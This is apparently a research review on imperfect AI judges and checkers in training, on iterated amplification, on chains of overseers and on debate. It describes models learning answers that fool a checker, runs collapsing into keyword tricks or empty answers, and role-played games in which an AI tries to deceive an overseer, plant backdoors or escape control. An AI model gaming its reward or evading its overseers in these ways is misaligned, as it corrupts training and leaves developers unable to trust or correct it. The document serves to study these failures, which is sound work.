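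The gap was so large partly because the model's accuracy was low. Zhou had the model answer in a fixed format with its reasoning switched off, so it solved only a fifth of these grade-school problems. When the model could reason first, it was 84% accurate on a variant of the test, and the gap after training was only 0.086. On TruthfulQA, where accuracy was 89%, the gap was slightly negative.

However, the gap can be small even when the judge is bad at spotting errors. In the run with reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, but there were fewer wrong answers to accept. The low-accuracy results are therefore most relevant to models working on problems near the limit of their ability, where mistakes are common.

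Even without training, a large gap can open between the judge's approval and the true pass rate. Zhou had a 1.7-billion-parameter model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and used the model's own verdicts to choose among them. Choosing from 16 programs instead of taking a single one widened the gap from 0.20 to 0.59, while the true pass rate, measured on hidden tests, rose only from 27% to 29%.

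The other tests of generality had mixed results. When Gemma 3 12B was both policy and judge, the pass rate rose substantially in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two. The effect was weaker with Llama 3.1 8B in both roles, because Llama initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers. All the trained models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and most of the training used grade-school mathematics.

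### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring helped little. After self-play, a judge with these instructions still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers in a 128-question sample. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and to accept the model's answer only if they matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the model's answer throughout.

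The sample contained only about 90 wrong answers, so 1.2% is roughly one mistake. The result is supported by a related test on all 1,319 questions, in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer and accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones. Zhou concludes that seeing a proposed answer normally draws the judge toward agreeing with it.

Some of the improvement may come from extra computation rather than independence. In the Gemma experiments, the anchored judge could write at most 256 tokens, while the independent solver, Qwen3 4B, had reasoning switched on and could write up to 2,048. Zhou attributes the main result to the order of the steps alone, but a comparison with equal computation would be more convincing.

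The new procedure also limits false positives if the judge reaches its answer independently. The judge can then accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself, so its false-positive rate is at most its own error rate on the problems that the model gets wrong. Zhou puts this limit at about 7% for the 4-billion-parameter judge. The limit applies to systematic errors as well as random ones, though training could still push the model toward the wrong answers that the judge shares.

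Zhou also used the independent solver's verdicts as the training reward. Over three runs on the 128-question sample, the solver accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, and the pass rate was no longer inflated. Accuracy stayed about the same.

This guarantee assumes that the judge can produce a correct answer itself, which is a stronger assumption than that it can recognize one. The judge answered 93% of the grade-school problems correctly. On the coding problems, answering first reduced the 8-billion-parameter judge's gap from 0.38 to 0.23, but it increased the 1.7-billion-parameter judge's gap from 0.59 to 0.64, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. The method also needs answers that a program can compare exactly, which excludes essays, research plans and most other work that people use AI judges for.

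## Reinforcement learning with a checker that makes mistakes

When a program can check answers, the judge can be a checker that passes or fails each one, and training makes passing answers more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The checker may compare a final number with an answer key, run code against unit tests (inputs with known correct outputs), or be another AI model that gives a verdict.

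In some self-play systems, one copy of the model writes a programming task with its tests, and another copy tries to solve it. The setter earns a reward for tasks that the solver passes only some of the time. A faulty checker can do extra damage here by making a bad task look suitably difficult. If the tests pass half of all answers at random, the pass rate is 50% however good the solver is. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 61.9% of model-written tests for code repairs were defective and rejected the reference solution.

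Most of the theorems so far leave the judge's accuracy out. Rad and colleagues put it in as a variable.

### How GRPO uses passes and fails

Rad and colleagues analyzed Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for this kind of training. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers. The algorithm takes each answer's reward (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the answer's advantage, determines how strongly the update raises or lowers that answer's probability.

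If 2 of 8 answers pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the share of the model's answers to a problem that are wrong, and write TPR and FPR for the true- and false-positive rates, so that J = TPR − FPR. The share of answers that pass is

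q = (1 − p)·TPR + p·FPR = TPR − J·p

The standard deviation of the reward is σ = √(q(1 − q)), so the average advantages are

correct answers: (TPR − q)/σ = J·p/σ

wrong answers: (FPR − q)/σ = −J·(1 − p)/σ

The gap between them is J/σ. To turn this into a speed, Rad and colleagues treat the model as choosing between a correct and a wrong way of answering. An update changes the log-odds of the wrong one in proportion to p(1 − p) times the gap, and a change in log-odds changes p by a further factor of p(1 − p). With learning rate η, this gives

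dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · [p(1 − p)]²

Everything on the right-hand side apart from J and the minus sign is positive. Wrong answers therefore become rarer when J is positive and more common when J is negative, which is the threshold described earlier. At J = 0, their share only drifts at random. Allowing several correct and several wrong ways of answering changes how fast the share moves but not the threshold. If the model never gives a correct answer, p stays at 1 whatever the value of J.

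Rad and colleagues summarize the positive case as "rate, not fate", meaning that errors slow the training but don't change where it ends up. They estimate that a checker with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as much training as a perfect one. That is about right early in training, but σ also changes as the model improves. For a checker that errs on a quarter of correct answers and a quarter of wrong ones, solving the equation gives 2.4 times as many steps as with a perfect checker to cut wrong answers from 50% to 10%, and nearly 5 times as many to reach 1%.

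The slogan also depends on training without a KL penalty. With a penalty, the share of wrong answers settles where the penalty balances the reward, and a lower J leaves that share closer to the starting model's.

### Three checkers

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers to a hard problem and only 20 are correct.

| Checker | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy | J |
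|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 18 of 20 | 588 of 980 | 41% | +0.30 |
| Coin flip | 10 of 20 | 490 of 980 | 50% | 0 |
| Strict | 1 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 88% | −0.05 |

The most accurate checker is the only harmful one. It is accurate because nearly all the answers are wrong and it rejects most of them. But only 1 of the 99 answers it accepts is correct, about half the share among all 1,000, so rewarding accepted answers makes correct ones rarer. Although the lenient checker accepts hundreds of wrong answers, 3% of all the answers it accepts are correct, compared with 2% overall.

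### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They randomly flipped some of the unit tests' verdicts, at separate rates for correct and wrong answers. The table shows the share of 594 held-out problems that the model solved on its first attempt after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8%.

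| J | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |

These results support the threshold at zero. They don't show whether noisy training eventually catches up, because every noisy run was still behind when training stopped. Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about the end point.

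The equation can explain why the two checkers with J = 0.3 gave different results. When 87% of answers are wrong, σ is 0.19 for the checker that makes only false negatives and 0.44 for the one that makes only false positives, so learning should start more than twice as fast with the first. Rad and colleagues instead connect the difference to their formulas for late training, but under those formulas the checker without false negatives should do better.

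The collapse at J = −0.1 is harder to explain. According to the equation, that run should have changed about an eighth as fast as the better run with J = 0.3, but it lost 12.6 points while the other gained 3.2. Rad and colleagues suggest that as a model deteriorates, it may write answers that exceed the length limit and automatically fail, which would lower J further.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested a larger model, Qwen3 8B, on short Python problems with three unit tests each. An answer's reward was the share of tests it passed. In their main experiment, they reversed all the test results for a group of 16 answers with a set probability, making a new random choice each time the problem came up. Reversing the results flips the sign of every advantage in the group, so at an error rate of 20% the average advantage is still 60% of its correct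 value. The table shows the true reward on 90 held-out problems, averaged over three to six runs.

| Error rate | J | Peak reward | Reward late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.896 | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.880 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.817 | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.599 | 0.355 |

Error rates up to 20% reduce performance by less than a point late in training, although the 95% interval at 20% includes a loss of 2.9 points. How the errors are distributed within a group of answers also matters. When Plesner and colleagues flipped each answer's results separately at a rate of 10%, the peak dropped to 0.864, probably because separate flips scramble the comparisons between answers in a group.

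A second experiment seems to contradict the threshold. Plesner and colleagues varied the false positive and false negative rates separately, using one random seed per setting. The peak reward was 0.892 when both rates were 5% and 0.781 when both were 50%, where J is zero. The untrained model scored 0.487, so training appears to have improved it substantially even with a checker that gave no information about correctness.

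Much of that gain may have come from formatting. Plesner and colleagues gave answers without a code block a penalty of −0.25 and added no errors to that penalty. At J = 0, an answer with a code block earned 0.5 on average whether or not the code worked, so training still strongly favored including one. Early answers often hit the length limit before finishing, so learning to finish would raise the score without any improvement in programming. Also, 0.781 is the best score at any point in training. In the main experiment's four runs at 50%, the average score late in training was below the untrained model's, and the final scores varied widely, as one would expect from drift.

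Gupta and Joshi describe a similar puzzle in mathematics. Random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, but did little for Llama models. Researchers still disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test, since it could reproduce the rest of more than half the problems when given the first 60% of each.

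A positive J doesn't guarantee success in practice either. Gupta and Joshi report that when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on MATH-500, only 4 points below its score when trained without errors. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, even though J is 0.4 at that rate.

### When errors depend on the answer

In all these experiments, the checker's errors were random. The optimistic reading assumes that all wrong answers to a problem are equally likely to pass, and that this probability stays the same during training. Rad and colleagues note that their equation still gives the direction of learning at each moment if the error rates change, but they held the rates fixed in their experiments.

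Suppose instead that some wrong answers contain something that fools the checker. Ordinary wrong answers pass at rate a, fooling ones pass at a higher rate b, and s is the share of wrong answers that are fooling. Then

FPR = (1 − s)·a + s·b

J = TPR − a − s·(b − a)

J falls as s rises, and it becomes negative when

s > (TPR − a)/(b − a)

This can happen only if b is greater than TPR, meaning that fooling answers pass more often than correct ones. For example, if the checker accepts 80% of correct answers, 10% of ordinary wrong ones and 95% of fooling ones, J turns negative once about 82% of the wrong answers are fooling. The table shows how training reaches that point if each round multiplies an answer's probability by the exponential of its pass rate, a simpler update than GRPO's.

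| Round | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Fooling | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 79% | 1% | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 75% | 18% | 7% | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 85% | 3% | 12% | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 12 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.95 | −0.15 |
| 20 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.95 | −0.15 |
| 40 | 5% | 0% | 95% | 0.95 | −0.15 |

Training works well at first and accuracy peaks just as J reaches zero. A test before training would have put J at 0.69.

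Egashira and colleagues found that a model can collapse even if J never becomes negative. In their arithmetic experiments, one checker accepted every correct answer and any answer containing the word "python". Its true-positive rate was 1, so J couldn't fall below zero. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy still ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a perfect checker. With "Certainly" as the keyword, accuracy leveled off at 64.3%.

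When the keyword was "Certainly", the models opened with it and then mostly reasoned correctly. When it was "python", they wrote code that they couldn't run and then made up an answer. Egashira and colleagues concluded that the outcome depends mainly on how common a rewarded habit is at the start and whether it tends to accompany correct answers.

Rad and colleagues' model does not predict this collapse because it treats each way of answering as always correct or always wrong. In real training, the same method can produce both right and wrong answers. Suppose working through the sum gives the right answer 20% of the time, while writing code gives it 1% of the time but always passes the checker. If the model being trained writes code in 5% of its answers, J is 0.94. But code passes five times as often as working through the sum, so training that mainly changes the choice of method will push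 accuracy toward 1%.

Systematic false negatives did less harm in these experiments. When Egashira and colleagues had the checker reject every answer in English, their Qwen model learned to reply in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual.

### Errors in real checkers

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied naturally occurring checker errors. The MBPP programming problems come with about three tests each, and a later project added about a hundred more per problem. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the original tests in five runs and on the extra tests in five separate runs. Before training, about 15% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones.

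The share of such programs among rewarded answers barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. On held-out problems, the copy trained on the extra tests was only 0.2 points ahead, with a 90% interval from −0.4 to 0.7. The share didn't grow in two other small models either, even in runs twice as long, although the test on one of them could have missed a modest rise.

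Zhang points out that this result differs from Rad and colleagues' theory, which predicts that wrong answers die out when J is positive. The algebra above may explain the flat trend. Unit tests give the same verdict on a program every time, so a wrong program that passes once will pass as reliably as a correct one. In the formula, b then equals TPR, so the two kinds of program grow at the same rate and the wrong ones keep their share of the rewards.

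Even so, the errors were concentrated in certain problems. In about 12% of the groups with at least one pass, every passing program was a false positive, so training reinforced only programs that failed the extra tests. Some of these failing programs were correct, though. Zhang checked all 2,821 false positives from the first model, confirmed that 48% were wrong, and attributed most of the rest to causes such as faulty extra tests.

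AI checkers seem riskier. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with AI judges that predicted whether the code would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true reward peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked early at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. They trained only once with each judge. Gupta and Joshi cite another experiment in which 5 of 10 training runs with an AI judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

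### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, a simple formula removes their average effect:

corrected reward = (reward − FPR)/J

With a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.2, the corrected reward is 1.14 for a pass and −0.29 for a fail. It then averages 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. As with the corrected DPO loss, dividing by a small J amplifies the remaining noise. GRPO's normalization would cancel the correction, so researchers apply the correction after normalizing, and it then works much like a higher learning rate.

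Gupta and Joshi review two tests of methods that correct for a checker's errors. Cai and colleagues used a version that needs only the false-negative rate, which they estimated during training by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small AI checker. This method raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when they planted false negatives that depended on the answer's format. With real checkers, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated both the false-positive and false-negative rates from labeled examples and gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics.

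These corrections treat all wrong answers alike. In the example with fooling answers, applying the formula with the starting error rates gives correct answers an average reward of 1 and fooling answers 1.22, so training still favors the fooling ones. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either method against errors that a model can learn to exploit. They also cite Zhu and Kang, who trained on answer keys containing the model's own typical mistakes. In that training, Cai and colleagues' correction failed even with the true error rates.

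Egashira and colleagues tried replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one on some steps. Doing so on one step in ten was enough to rescue most of the runs that had leveled off, but preventing the "python" collapse required it on every second step.

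## Iterated amplification: an induction that needs reliable steps

Some questions, such as which of two designs for a city's transit system is better, have no answer key for a checker to use, and one person may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed training models on such questions through iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones that the current model can already answer.

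### The training loop

In iterated amplification, a person H answers a question with help from the current model X. H asks X a subquestion, reads the answer, asks another, and finally writes an answer to the original question. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for this combination of H and several copies of X. X then learns to give the combination's answers without the subquestions. The improved X becomes H's assistant, and the cycle repeats. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) summarizes the scheme as repeatedly training a model M to imitate Amp(M), a person answering with M's help.

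At first X answers at random, so H works alone and X learns to copy H's answers to simple questions. H can then use X's answers to handle slightly harder questions. To compare two transit designs, for example, H might ask about usefulness, cost and risks, and a later version of X could answer the cost question, having learned from H's work on construction and maintenance. If all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H. If each member delegates to three others, ten levels of delegation involve almost 90,000 people.

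AlphaZero's training has a similar loop, in which a search improves on the network's moves and the network learns to imitate the search. But the rules of chess determine who won, while in iterated amplification nothing outside the loop defines a good answer. Christiano and colleagues describe the objective as implicit in how H coordinates the copies of X. The judge is H and the copies together, because X is trained on their combined answers as if they were correct.

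### The safety argument

The case for trusting the final model works like a mathematical induction. It starts from H's own answers to simple questions, which we trust. Now suppose that the current model is reliable up to some level of difficulty. The next model will be reliable on somewhat harder questions if:

- H splits each harder question into subquestions that the current model can answer;
- H combines the sub-answers correctly;
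- H notices bad sub-answers before they spoil the result;
- the next model imitates the combination without acquiring new faults.

Repeating this step would extend reliability from simple questions to ones that no person could answer alone.

This argument is not a theorem, because a proof would need an exact definition of reliability and a limit on how much reliability each step can lose, and the 2018 paper gives neither. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post summarizing Christiano's plan, calls it a "hope" that the resulting AI stays aligned with its user. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano writes that he doesn't yet have a solution and invites arguments that the approach faces insurmountable obstacles.

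Christiano and colleagues name one key assumption, that a person can coordinate several copies of X to perform better than a single copy. They point out that the gain can be small, since X can still learn from ten copies that do 10% better than one. That may be enough to keep X improving on average, but the induction needs each step to be reliable, and a team that is better on average can still pass on a particular kind of mistake in every round.

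### What the 2018 experiments tested

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five algorithmic tasks. In one, a permutation moves each of 64 items to a new position, and the model must work out where an item ends up after a number of applications, such as 12. One can split this question by asking where the item is after six applications, and then where six more would take an item from that position. The other tasks included finding the shortest path through a network and evaluating variables defined in terms of one another.

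A hand-coded algorithm replaced the person. It always split the questions and combined the answers properly, and it received correct answers to basic lookups, such as where a single application moves an item. In the shortest-path task, it also returned a question mark instead of a distance if the model proposed a first stop that wasn't next to the starting point.

The experiments therefore mainly tested imitation. The model learned all five tasks, with at worst a modest slowdown compared with training on the true answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting algorithm per task, whereas ordinary training used tens of millions of correct examples. This is evidence that the loop can be stable without an outside source of truth when the splitting is right. Christiano and colleagues state that it is not evidence about whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.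 In OpenAI's announcement of the work, Christiano and Amodei expected later versions to include feedback from actual humans.

### How errors compound

If a procedure has 100 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, all of them succeed only 37% of the time. To get the whole procedure right 90% of the time, each step must succeed about 99.9% of the time.

Repeated splitting makes the number of steps grow quickly. Suppose each answer depends on two answers from the level below, any wrong one spoils the result, and imitation adds a 1% chance of error at each level. Accuracy is then 99% at the first level, 97% at the second, 73% at the fifth and 0.003% at the tenth. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this on the permutation task, which went five levels deep. At each level, the combination was slightly less accurate than the model was one level down.

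Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how errors compound in a current model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*. The model carried out chains of 16 calculations, each of which multiplied the previous result by one number, added another and kept the last 16 digits. From an error rate of 4.9% per step, they predicted that 45% of the chains would be correct. The model got 51 of 100 right, a difference that could be due to chance. However, error rates differed sharply between points in a chain, so a single rate for all steps didn't fit their repeated samples.

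Errors compound less if something catches bad steps. Zhao and colleagues analyzed a procedure that discards a step's result and retries unless the result passes all t checks. Each check multiplies the odds that an accepted result is wrong by the false-positive rate divided by the true-positive rate. If 5% of results are wrong, and a check accepts 90% of correct results and 20% of wrong ones, then about 1.2% of the results that pass one check are wrong.

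| Checks per step | Wrong results among those accepted | Chance that 100 steps all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 31% |
| 2 | 0.26% | 77% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 94% |

More checks help whenever the true-positive rate exceeds the false-positive rate, the same threshold Rad and colleagues found for training. But the calculation assumes that the checks are independent. If a check always gives the same verdict on the same result, running it a second and third time adds nothing, and the chance of success stays at 31%.

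Splitting a task and checking the parts can work better than a single attempt. Zhao and colleagues linked mathematics problems into chains of 16, where each problem used the answer to an earlier one. GPT-6 Astra reached the right final answer on 65 of 70 chains when given each whole chain at once, and on all 70 when it worked one problem at a time and checked each answer. The difference is small enough to be partly luck, and the researchers had built the chains themselves, so the way to split each task was known in advance.

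### Majority votes and shared mistakes

To keep errors down, Christiano proposes reliability amplification, which uses several copies of the model for each decision. In his version, three copies discuss a problem, each proposes an action, and all three vote on which proposals to approve. In a simpler scheme that takes the majority of five independent answers, each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 99.1% of the time. Over 100 steps, the chance that every step is right is 0.003% with one answer per step, 42% with five and 97% with eleven.

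In each round of iterated amplification, splitting a question raises the error rate and voting can lower it. Christiano argued that voting more than offsets splitting if the initial error rate is low enough. Suppose each answer needs ten sub-answers, any bad one spoils it, and three independent attempts at the whole answer then go to a vote. An error rate of 0.1% rises to 1% after splitting and falls to 0.03% after the vote, so the next round starts with a lower error rate. An error rate of 1% rises to 9.6% and falls only to 2.6%, and two more rounds take it to 13% and then 86%. Under these assumptions, the error rate shrinks from round to round only if it starts below about 0.35%.

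Voting also works only if the copies' answers can match. Christiano describes a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks at random. If the copies with good answers can't recognize each other's as good, the vote can't lower the error rate below 1%. Voting on long plans is harder still, because three copies may each have a sensible plan whose steps don't fit with the others'. And if a bad copy is much more capable than the good ones, it may sway the discussion.

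These figures hold only if the voters' mistakes are independent, but the voters are copies of one model. If every copy makes the same mistake on 5% of questions, voting can't bring the error rate below 5%. Suppose a single copy is right 90% of the time, with half its errors shared and half independent. Five votes would raise its accuracy to 94.9%, compared with 99.1% if all errors were independent, and no number of votes would raise it past 95%. At 95% accuracy per step, all 100 steps would succeed 0.6% of the time.

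If each copy is wrong more often than right, voting lowers accuracy, just as averaging a biased judge's scores can. When each copy is right 40% of the time, the majority of five is right only 32% of the time. Christiano treats inputs that reliably cause failure as a separate problem, which he calls security amplification.

The training loop also carries shared mistakes forward, because the next model learns the majority's wrong answer as if it were correct, and its copies will then agree on it. As X improves, H asks different subquestions, so an error rate of 5% on early questions may not hold for later ones. Christiano and colleagues note that the training questions must cover every subquestion that comes up, and that a realistic application would leave this to the system's designer.

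Shared errors can be very rare on a suitable task. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a language-model system made more than a million consecutive moves in the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle without a mistake. It drew at least three answers for each move and kept sampling until the vote was decided. A shared mistake on even one move in 100,000 would have caused about ten errors. The puzzle suits voting unusually well because each move has one correct answer that follows from a simple rule. Even so, a few moves took notably more votes than the rest, which suggests that errors depend on the input to some extent. The paper mentions these moves as a possible cause for concern.

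### What newer theorems require at each step

Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, proved a theorem for a related procedure that doesn't retrain the model. At each step, the model proposes k next steps, critics reject some of them, and a selector compares the remaining ones in pairs by majority vote. The system fails with probability at most

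L · [ B + R + k² · exp(−βm − 2rσ²) ]

L is the largest number of steps needed. B is the probability of a blind spot, where the model would never propose a useful next step, and R is the probability that it could propose one but doesn't in k attempts. Each of m critic calls rejects a bad proposal with probability at least β. The selector votes r times on each pair of proposals, and in a single vote between a useful proposal and a bad one, it picks the useful one with probability at least 1/2 + σ.

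The selector can therefore be weak, but it must be better than chance at every state the system might reach. With 100 steps, eight proposals per step, no critics and a selector that is right 60% of the time, about 555 votes per pair reduce the selection part of the bound on failure probability to 10%. The votes on each pair must be independent, but errors at different steps need not be, because the proof adds up the failure probabilities. A 5% blind spot at each step would add 100 × 0.05 = 5 to the bound, putting it above 1, so the theorem would guarantee nothing.

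Sunkaraneni and colleagues also show that good proposals alone don't make a good selector possible. In their example, all but one of M actions are useful, but the selector has no information about which one is bad, and sampling more actions doesn't provide any. For iterated amplification, this means H needs some way to tell good sub-answers from bad ones beyond knowing that X usually gives good ones.

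Their main experiment used 500 software-repair tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. A small model, GPT-5.4 nano, solved 67.0% of the tasks in one attempt. Given eight attempts, it produced at least one correct solution for 79.0% of the tasks, and using the selector raised the share solved from 67.0% to 76.4%. With another model, Qwen3.6-27B, giving the selector access to the code repository raised σ from 0.04 to 0.09 and the share of tasks solved from 67.0% to 69.6%. These values of σ are averages, whereas the theorem needs a positive value at every state. In another test, a selector that favored wrong answers did worse than no selection at all. They acknowledge that most of the experiments involved a single choice between finished solutions and so didn't test how errors build up over many steps.

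*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) proves that repeating a check on one fixed answer makes the verdict more consistent. The proof assumes that the checker accepts each possible answer either at least two-thirds of the time or at most one-third of the time. The majority verdict of N independent runs then differs from the checker's usual verdict with probability at most e^(−N/18), or 0.4% for 101 runs. Repetition doesn't change which answers the checker tends to accept, and their correctness has to be assumed separately.

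Lu distinguishes checking the same answer repeatedly from drawing new answers until one passes. Suppose a checker accepts any given wrong answer 10% of the time. Taking the majority of five independent checks lowers that to 0.9%. But if the model writes 50 wrong answers and the checker checks each one once, the chance that at least one passes is 99.5%. Lu adds that correlated calls to an AI judge don't meet the theorem's conditions, and that repeated agreement is no evidence that the judge is sound.

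### Ought's experiments with people

The 2018 experiments left open whether people can split up real questions. Ought, a research nonprofit, studied this under the name factored cognition, which means solving a problem by dividing it into many small tasks, done by people who each see only part of the problem.

In one early series, Ought (2018) had people work on programming puzzles in relays, with each person working for ten minutes and leaving notes for the next. Across 281 attempts on 40 puzzles, they solved four. This is weak evidence about splitting up work in particular, because some participants couldn't have solved the puzzles alone. In seven other sessions, six of them on reading-comprehension questions, people split questions recursively. Reading-comprehension questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the groups at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought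 called the experiments exploratory and described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

By 2019 Ought had switched from splitting the task to splitting the evaluation of answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a setup in which an honest expert and one who tries to mislead read a music review and give different answers to a question about it. The judge, who can read at most 650 characters, may ask up to six follow-up questions, each of which goes to a new judge in the same way. Ought reported that it hadn't yet shown this to work reliably. Even skilled participants made mistakes, so Ought planned to give each subtask to several people and take a vote. One question grew to 195 assignments for 22 people and was still unfinished after two months.

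The clearest measurements came from Ought (2020). Experts wrote claims about film reviews, some true and some false, and supported each with a tree of subclaims and quotations. Other experts added quotations as rebuttals. Judges then rated single steps without seeing the rest, and a claim passed only if every step did. On 49 claims, accuracy was 55% when judges saw only the claim, 65% with quotations and 69% with both quotations and subclaims. With both, the procedure passed 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones.

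Those figures are probably too high, because Ought chose the rules for combining ratings separately for each kind of tree, after seeing the results. Three other rules for the largest trees gave accuracies of 55%, 59% and 67%. Ought also couldn't tell whether subclaims really helped more than quotations alone.

Judges disagreed widely, which more votes could help with, but they also had a systematic bias toward believing claims. The average rating was above 50% for most steps, even when the claim was false. Nine false claims passed under one of the rules, and in eight of them judges missed that the evidence didn't support part of the claim. One false claim was that a film features high-school activists. Its supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", and only the rest of the review made clear that they were older. The format contributed to this because rebuttals could only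 quote the review, not explain what was missing.

In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Ought's later work with language models, a developer designed the splits and improved them by finding the steps that failed. The developer always had the correct answer for comparison. This is a practical way to build a question-answering system, but iterated amplification is meant for questions where nobody has the answer.

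### Chains of overseers

A similar induction appears in plans where a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees a still stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify this process in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping its control. From the results, they fitted lines relating skill in each role to general ability, measured by Elo rating, the scale used in chess. A 400-point lead in a game's own ratings gives the stronger side a 91% chance of winning.

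They then estimated the chance that a whole chain of overseers succeeds against a final model 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
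| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses is right half the time, so the debate figure is less encouraging than it looks. In Wargames, another language model decided whether the AI had escaped, so that result also depends on an AI judge. The estimates for all four games fall further as the gap grows.

The formula multiplies the overseer's chances of winning at each step. Each added step makes the gaps smaller but adds another chance to fail. Suppose an overseer beats an equally able opponent 99% of the time and an opponent 800 points more able 50% of the time. Suppose also that each point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles. Covering the 800 points then succeeds 50% of the time in one step, 83% in two steps and 88% in five. Using more than five steps lowers the overall chance of success. If the opponent has the advantage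 even at equal ability, a single step appears to be best.

Engels and colleagues simulated only single steps, and they acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors compound or partly cancel. Two steps that each succeed 76% of the time would both succeed 58% of the time if they were independent, but dependence could put that figure anywhere from 52% to 76%. The overseers in their games were also ordinary models instructed to play that role. In a real chain, each overseer after the first would be a model that a weaker one had approved, and it might have kept faults the weaker one missed. Its chance of winning the next round could then be lower than the fitted line predicts.

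## Debate theorems and the human oracle they query

Several theorems support debate, but none supports iterated amplification, a related method. In debate, two models argue over which part of an answer is wrong, and a person judges only that part.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models on a two-player, zero-sum game. Both players see a question and give an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which player gave the most true and useful information. After training, developers can use the model's answers without running the debate.

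Suppose two players, Alice and Bob, debate where a traveler should go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one player has nothing more to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge never hears the full case for either place, but a single line of argument is good evidence if both players always make their best reply.

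Debate depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting.

### The PSPACE theorem

To analyze the game mathematically, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H, whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

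Working alone, H can answer the questions in the class P. If a model supplies a solution for H to check, H can also settle questions in NP, whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. With two players, Alice needs a statement x that survives every reply y that Bob could make:

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

Here q is the question, and an output of 1 means Alice wins. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers the class PSPACE, which contains every question an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limited number of turns.

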